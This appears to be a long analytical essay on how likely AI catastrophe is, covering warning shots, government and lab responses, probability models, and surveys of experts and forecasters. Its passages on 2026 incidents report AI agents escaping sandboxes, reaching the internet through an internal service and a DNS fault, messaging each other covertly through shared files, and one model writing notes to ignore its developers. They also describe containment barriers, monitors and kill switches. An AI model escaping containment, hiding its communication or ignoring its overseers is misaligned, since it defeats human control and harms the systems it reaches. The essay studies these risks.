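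*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) restates Soares's case and considers two replies, that AI might call for an easier kind of government action than pandemics do, and that governments may respond better once sensible advisers hold more senior posts. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a government can be bad at one thing and good at something harder, so COVID-19 is only one example and leaves perhaps a 10 percent hope of sane policy on AGI. Other commenters looked for examples of government success. One recalled that Anders Sandberg had studied past bans and found that things are easy to ban if nobody much wants them, as with chemical weapons and human cloning. Another proposed nuclear weapons, which many governments wanted and few have. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and had power over smaller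 countries, whereas today the leading powers are building advanced AI themselves.

The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought Soares was looking in the wrong place. Their hopes for a warning shot rested on AI companies, which might put more work into alignment and adopt particular techniques once the danger was plain. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, gave less than a 10 percent chance of a warning shot, an 80 percent chance that developers would then shift their efforts towards safety, and a 70 percent chance that the shift would be enough, for a total of less than 5.6 percent. Eli Lifland gave a 75 percent chance of warning shots, but only a 5 percent chance that even a well-prepared and well-executed response would decide the outcome. His total was 0.66 percent. If a warning shot had already happened, Larsen's other figures would give 56 percent, while Lifland's would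 still give less than 1 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a response would be big enough.

### Gain-of-function research as a test

Soares made his bet in 2021, so there is now some evidence to check it against. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes the kind of work he had in mind. The virologist Troy Sutton found that H7N9, a bird flu, could sometimes infect ferrets in neighbouring cages and picked up new mutations while doing so. In 2018 he proposed putting those mutations into the virus and measuring how well it infected ferrets.

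The US government had already stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories. It lifted that pause three years later. After COVID-19, it took until May 2024 to announce a new policy on risky pathogen research. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, thought the policy better than the old one but contradictory in places, with some practices "destined to fail" (*GOF*, 2024). In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, suspended it at home, and demanded a stricter policy within 120 days.

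Soares still wins most of the bet. He asked whether the research would stop conclusively and worldwide, and an order restricting American funding falls far short of that. The United States also went backwards on vaccines in August 2025, when its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Soares was wrong that society would squander the warning completely, since the order is a real restriction. But it came more than five years after the pandemic began, and after a change of government that had other causes. The episode also counts against Sandberg's rule, because this research has been hard to ban even though hardly anyone wants it.

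### OpenAI after the July break-in

The best-documented response to an AI warning shot so far is OpenAI's, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company called the incident a warning shot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got round the controls that separated them from the internet by going through Artifactory, an internal service that stores software components. Agents that should have had no contact also exchanged messages by writing files to Artifactory. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not plan to release. Artifactory broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident a day later.

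OpenAI could have acted sooner. It saw models escaping their sandbox in late May but let the test continue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw a security issue, and only later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Alignment, containment and the staff's response to the first alarms all failed in the same incident.

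In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest planned model for two weeks and held back its largest training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the July incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. The company also tightened its sandboxes and network access and, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, moved resources towards safety.

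These changes did not close every gap. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a fault in its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job still ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, and its kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

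OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the arrangements that followed. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits each model's permissions, virtual machines that separate the job from the computers underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that staff can find the holes first. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central control room can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the output stops even if the control room breaks down.

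OpenAI's actions show that it was correcting its failures. The security response to the first known escapes in May came more than a month later, in July. In September, OpenAI responded in less than three hours. Containment had failed again, but this time monitoring worked as a backup and caught the failure. The automatic stop and the control room both address the delay that the September incident exposed.

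The episode also shows shared weakness. The September escape happened after the August tightening, through a different hole. Four days before the escape, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, the earliest from the previous October, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In one, models exchanged answers through Artifactory across training samples that should have been separate. In another, a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore developers' messages.

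OpenAI also lifts its strictest containment when the research stage ends. After a safety review, employees can use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. From then on, OpenAI depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. It accepts that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so its tests have to show that the model has become safe enough before employees start using it this way.

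### Rival companies and governments

Correction at OpenAI does little unless its rivals slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that applies to all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government authority to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his ideas were received coolly outside Anthropic.

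OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading labs and to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. In Congress, two Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with a Democrat among the original cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These proposals show that people in competing companies and in both parties recognize the same gap, which is a precondition for correcting it, but none yet obliges a developer to do anything.

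In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order was not a response to an AI failure; the department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order in June had described only a voluntary framework.

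This shows that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, which pessimists might have doubted, though it shows neither correction nor shared weakness. Power over releases would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was never due for release. Constantin notes that European rules may not cover that model either.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR guessed that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR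 also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

That is a shared weakness, because several safeguards depend on capability staying limited, and the companies are working hard to increase it. The review itself is a modest correction, since Anthropic gave a critic access to unpublished material and the critic published an unflattering verdict. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published reports. These groups can tell a company that its evidence is too weak, but they have no power to make it stop.

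### Is humanity becoming unusually competent about AI?

Soares named one development that would defeat his argument, unusual competence about AGI, and one can read the events of 2026 as the start of it. The American order on gain-of-function funding came five years after the pandemic, but OpenAI was holding back its largest training run within seven weeks of discovering the July attack. Soares had predicted that a warning shot probably wouldn't even dent the momentum behind AI research, but the July attack did. He had also expected people to explain the failure away, but OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its security controls had been too weak and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

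The September pause is better evidence of competence than the August one. Even a badly run company has to do something when its AI has broken into another firm's systems. In September the agent had only sent questions to a chatbot, and OpenAI still stopped its most important work for eleven days.

The less hopeful reading is that these responses fall far short of what Soares requires, which is for humanity to handle AI better than it handles anything else. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. It discloses incidents voluntarily, because the industry has no common standard for doing so. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have cautioned that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, the reforms are partly catching up with ordinary good practice. OpenAI also says it is still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments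 that aviation and nuclear power use to justify their systems, so by its own account its safety arguments can't yet match those of existing industries.

The present level of competence favors the pessimistic reading. The trend is more encouraging, but the evidence for it covers less than half a year and mostly one company. The July attack was also far too small to test Soares's claim about trillion-dollar disasters. It gave him hope about public awareness, which is different from thinking that institutions have passed the test.

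### Safeguards that work against each other

Even a vigorous response to a warning can make things worse if a measure against one danger increases another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard writing in a personal capacity, explored this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory in July 2026. His main example is the choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but it also concentrates power in the few who have access. Distributing the models widely has the opposite effects.

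In one of his scenarios, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts all new models to the labs and the security services. China gives up open models and begins an intensive secret programme of its own. Each side fears what the other has hidden, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. In this scenario, society's reaction to the warning shot helps to cause the disaster.

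Barak adds that failures are more likely to go unnoticed in closed settings than in a product with millions of users, where many outsiders can spot problems. The July attack fits this worry, since it began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A pause could have similar side effects. Developers barred from training new models but still allowed to sell old ones might compete even harder for customers before the pause ends. Countries might race to work as close as possible to whatever threshold the rules set. Amodei's waiting period, which depends on how much stronger a model is, would need to guard against this. Barak still considers a pause that outsiders can verify an option worth considering, and the reason he finds most compelling is that it would let alignment research catch up.

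The same tension appeared in the 2022 discussion under So8res's post. One commenter hoped that governments would break up large technology companies, since many senators already wanted to. Another objected that breakups would create more competitors and a faster race. A third doubted that it would help if Washington treated AI as a serious national security issue, because it might then try to build the dangerous system before China did.

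Not every safeguard involves such a trade. Barak thinks better alignment, stronger screening of DNA orders and more use of AI by oversight bodies would help in most of his scenarios. He is also fairly hopeful about using AI models to monitor each other. In his view, today's models misbehave to complete their assigned task, for example by breaking a rule to finish it, rather than to pursue a secret goal of their own. The agent that asked a chatbot for help in September fits that description. If he is right, two models with different tasks would have no shared reason to collude, and adding monitors would catch more failures. Barak accepts that more capable models may start to scheme, and if they did, the monitors could fail together.

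Such conflicts can violate the assumption behind the proof that correlation helps survival. They also mean that a P(doom) covering only one kind of catastrophe can fall while the total risk rises. Suppose that restricting access to AI lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophic war from 5 to 12 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one of them rises from 24 to 25 percent. A P(doom) that counts only misalignment, as Soares's does, would still fall by a quarter.

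## How sure of incompetence must one be to reach 90 percent?

OpenAI's reforms in 2026 give some grounds to hope that humanity will respond competently to AI, and the COVID-19 record gives grounds to doubt it. Anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain must rate that hope as very slim, and a short calculation shows how slim. Let c be the chance that humanity responds competently to advanced AI, s₁ the chance of survival if it does, and s₀ the chance of survival if it doesn't. Then:

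P(survival) = c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₀

A P(doom) above 90 percent means this sum is below 10 percent. If s₁ is 80 percent and s₀ is 5 percent, c must be below about 7 percent. In general, c must be below (0.1 − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀) if s₀ is below 10 percent and s₁ is above it. The table gives this limit for several values.

| Survival without competence (s₀) | Limit on c if s₁ is 50% | If s₁ is 80% | If s₁ is 100% |
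|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 25% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, P(doom) can't exceed 75 percent even if incompetence is certain. Someone above 90 percent must therefore believe both that a competent response is very unlikely and that humanity almost never survives without one. Small changes in the second belief matter most. With c at 5 percent, s₁ at 80 percent and s₀ at 5 percent, P(doom) is about 91 percent. Raising s₁ to 100 percent lowers it only to about 90 percent, while doubling s₀ lowers it to 86.5 percent. This didn't show up in the two-world model because all ten conditions were treated as strictly required, which put s₀ at practically zero.

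The calculation also goes wrong if the meaning of "competent" shifts. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to an excellent response, 30 percent to a middling one and 65 percent to a poor one, with survival chances of 90, 25 and 1 percent. P(doom) is then about 87 percent. If only an excellent response counts as competent, c is 5 percent, but s₀ is nearly 9 percent because it includes the middling worlds. A forecaster who uses 1 percent for s₀ instead is treating the middling worlds as poor ones, and gets a P(doom) of almost 95 percent. Soares's strict standard for competence makes this mistake easy, because his s₀ has to cover worlds where institutions do only a decent job.

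### Why survival without competence might be very unlikely

Clumsy institutions often succeed by trying again. Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With six attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of success. If it faces three such problems, it has an 87 percent chance of solving them all with six attempts at each, but only a 6 percent chance with one attempt at each. If Yudkowsky is right that developers get only one critical try, the everyday record of companies and governments far overstates how prepared they are for AI. This is the best reason to think that s₀ is low, and it doesn't require institutions to be any worse at AI than at other things.

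The deadline Soares expects lowers s₀ further, since even a moderately hard alignment problem is fatal if solving it takes longer than the time available.

How much further depends on how long alignment takes, which nobody knows. Suppose the leading developer in a badly run world has six months, and a forecaster knows so little about the difficulty that every doubling of the time required, from one month to 100 years, seems equally likely. Six months is then enough in 25 percent of cases, and three years would be enough in about half. The developer must also use the solution. If a careless company did so a third of the time, s₀ would be about 8 percent, and if it did so half the time, about 13 percent. So a forecaster who knows this little about alignment needs a very low opinion of companies to get s₀ below 10 percent. Someone with good evidence that alignment takes decades would not need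 such a low opinion of them.

Developers who can't solve alignment may still be able to catch misaligned systems and correct them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. If it works, developers can survive failed attempts and try again. But they have to notice the misalignment while they can still retrain the system or switch it off, and a system capable of defeating humanity might prevent that.

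### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity could survive without doing much better than it does now. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he imagines a future in which the research fields and communities concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and discover nothing very surprising. He still sees a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which he defines in a footnote as more than 10 percent. If that is the right value for s₀, the chance of takeover can't reach 90 percent, however unlikely competence is. But part of Karnofsky's 10 percent may belong to c rather than s₀, because a government could still respond well in a world where these communities stay small.

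He splits survival into two problems. The first is for developers to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability, which he thinks could be trivial, extremely hard or anything in between. It may be easy if people can judge a model's behaviour accurately during training, because the model would then gain little from deceiving them. A model that has learned human concepts from vast amounts of text might also pick up "do what the supervisor intends" more readily than "fool the supervisor". Companies could add simple precautions, such as training AI "watchdogs" to make the best case that other AI systems are dangerous.

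The other problem is that somebody else may build a dangerous system later. Karnofsky hopes that safe systems would by then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do alignment research, patch security holes and watch for rogue AI. This research would not have to keep up with AI progress forever. One cheap alignment method that works on much stronger systems could be enough, and so could one demonstration of danger that persuades governments to enforce strict standards.

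Karnofsky discusses three common objections. AI may surpass human ability before anyone can use human-level systems to help. Human-level ability may be hard to get without ambitious, misaligned goals. And a few misaligned systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He considers each objection less than 50 percent likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is more than 12.5 percent (0.5³), which fits his estimate of more than 10 percent. But if each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are wrong falls to 9 percent. So if any one of them would be fatal, a person who disagrees only slightly with Karnofsky about each can reach a probability of doom above 90 percent. Positive correlation between the objections would make 90 percent harder to reach, because it would raise the chance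 that all three are wrong.

One of his reasons for hope is weaker now. He wrote that the most capable models of the time had been trained a great deal on human text and very little with reinforcement learning, and he guessed correctly that this would get worse. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the models in the July attack had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

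Karnofsky expects society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire", but he thinks most successful human ventures look like that up close. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. Smallpox is a weak precedent because health workers who missed an outbreak could go back and contain it. The nuclear record is more relevant because a full-scale war might have been beyond repair, but we can't tell from a single run of good outcomes how much was luck.

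Karnofsky also says that humanity needs a "playbook" more than a plan. A company needs a plan because it won't start by itself, but he thinks humanity could survive without one. The playbook's four parts are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and security against theft. He thinks modest progress on any of them helps, and that a big enough success on any one of the first three could put humanity in a good position even if the rest went poorly. He finds careful companies the trickiest part, because an AI company can do enormous harm, and he discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president. On Soares's list, by contrast, most successes are useless unless many others come with them.

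### Greenblatt's five plans

Political will can vary by degrees, and risk may vary with it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI abilities. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. Under Plan D, only a small team with limited computing power inside a company works on it, and under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

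Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The overall risk is an average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by each plan's probability, so it must lie between those two figures. If Plans A and E were the only possibilities and equally likely, the overall risk would be 41 percent. Even a person certain of Plan E would put the risk at only 75 percent, the ceiling in the last row of the table.

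These are one researcher's judgements, and Soares would reject the idea that humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving with almost no effort. Pessimists tend to claim both that political will matters enormously and that disaster is nearly certain without it. Greenblatt agrees with the first claim, since losing political will raises his estimate by 68 points, but not the second. He concludes that people should concentrate on advancing Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Soares would probably consider Plan C's lead too short, since he contrasts having six months to work out alignment with having three years.

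Takeover also differs from extinction. A permanent takeover counts as AI catastrophe because people lose control of the future, but some or all of them may live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI has about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction within 300 years and would on average kill about half of the people alive.

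An all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth. A very slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AI to spare them. One commenter agreed with the logic but gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even that much.

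With Greenblatt's figures, Plan E implies roughly a 19 percent chance of extinction through takeover (0.75 × 0.25), and even a certain takeover implies only 25 percent. So someone who predicts that everyone will die, unlike someone who predicts a permanent loss of control, has to defend a premise about what AI does after it takes over.

### Can a detailed model justify this much confidence?

A reader of Soares's 2022 post objected that even a good list of ways to fail can't support a P(doom) above 90 percent, because something outside the model may make the list irrelevant. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might stall for decades. Computer chips might stop improving, regulation might cripple AI research, or alignment might turn out to be easy. The reader claimed only that nobody had ruled these out, not that any of them was likely.

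The reader then described two kinds of argument that do justify extreme confidence. People are confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine in the next century because the laws of physics rule out even designs that nobody has imagined, not because one could list many ways in which such a machine might fail. An airline passenger can be confident of landing safely because any fairly likely cause of a crash would already have brought down some of the millions of commercial flights that take off each year. No physical law forbids surviving AGI, and there is no long record of civilizations trying to survive it.

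Another reader replied with rough estimates: less than 5 percent for a decades-long stall, less than 10 percent for regulation strong enough and early enough to prevent doom, and less than 10 percent for easy alignment. An end to progress in chips would delay AGI by only a few years. If all three chances were at their limits and independent, the chance of at least one escape from doom would be 23 percent. To keep that total below 10 percent, they would have to average no more than about 3.5 percent each. The second reader agreed that the objection defeats a P(doom) above 95 percent, and was defending only one above 50 percent.

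The same reader compared this to self-driving cars. In 2015, there were reasons to doubt that a badly programmed self-driving car would ever kill anybody: the technology might stall, or avoiding pedestrians might prove easy. Those reasons did not justify putting the probability below 50 percent. The first reader accepted this and put the 2015 probability somewhere between 50 and 95 percent. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

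The example shows that one can justify a fairly high estimate without a physical law or a long record. However, self-driving cars make a huge number of trips, and one death on any of them is enough to make the prediction true. The AI case is similar only if many dangerous systems each get a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and if people don't learn enough from early failures to prevent later ones.

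The objection is much stronger against 99 percent than against 91 percent. A forecaster at 90 percent expects to be wrong one time in ten, and people often reach that level on elections or business deals without relying on a law of nature. But they can check their past election forecasts, and there is no such record for forecasts about the end of human control.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected other kinds of events that extinction or takeover by AGI might resemble. These comparisons made AI control of the world look far more likely than human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and full of subjective choices, and asks readers not to treat the results as final. Such comparisons can provide a starting estimate, but a person who ends above 90 percent has to get most of the way there by argument. Unknown factors could make the danger worse than the argument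 suggests, but they could raise an estimate of 95 percent by at most 5 percentage points and could lower it by much more.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Few people who answer surveys about AI think doom is nearly certain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It also summarizes a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament and followed it with a smaller study of people who disagreed sharply, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The most recent figures are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which draws on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

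| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 of the AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 11 people sceptical of AI risk | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
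| 11 people concerned about AI risk | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The AI researchers' mean answer was 16.2 percent, more than three times their median, because a minority gave high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at most about one in twenty answered above 70 percent, and even fewer above 90 percent. The answers also give little support to dismissing the risk entirely, since between 41 and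 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

The LEAP question is only loosely related to doom. An AI-caused pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without ending human control, and AI could take control permanently while killing far fewer people. A low threshold for catastrophe can also make the numbers look alarming. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but losses above $100 billion were enough to qualify. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent.

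Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent beforehand to a slightly changed version of the question the AI researchers had answered. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to worry about AI risk more than most. The audience also answered more than two years later than the researchers, after a good deal of AI progress.

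Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every job. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs. Jobs consist of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that many answers depended on the wording. If researchers are this unsure of when such machines will arrive, their estimates of what will happen afterwards deserve even less trust.

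Experts may also underestimate how fast AI is moving. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. About a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One early success doesn't prove a 60 percent forecast wrong, but it is some reason to give more weight to the panel's 10 percent for rapid progress than to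 its 2 percent for slow progress.

Combining those two figures into one estimate requires a probability of rapid progress. The 23 percent given for rapid progress by 2030 in an earlier LEAP report was the experts' guess at what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario matched events best. The report's wording made this look like a probability, and the institute corrected it after a critic pointed out the difference in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

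Agreement is weak evidence when everyone draws on the same sources. Kauk asked 241 AI models the question about extinction and disempowerment, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, with a median of 10 percent. Those answers probably reflect published surveys and the choices developers made in training. Human experts also read each other's estimates, so a thousand answers may represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

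None of these surveys asked people for c, s₁ and s₀ separately. LEAP came closest to asking about competence. Its median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two people who both put P(doom) at 10 percent may have different reasons. One may be 90 percent sure of a competent response and certain of doom without one. The other may expect no competent response but still see a 90 percent chance of survival. If both became convinced that governments and companies would fail, the first would raise P(doom) to 100 percent and the second would stay at 10 percent.
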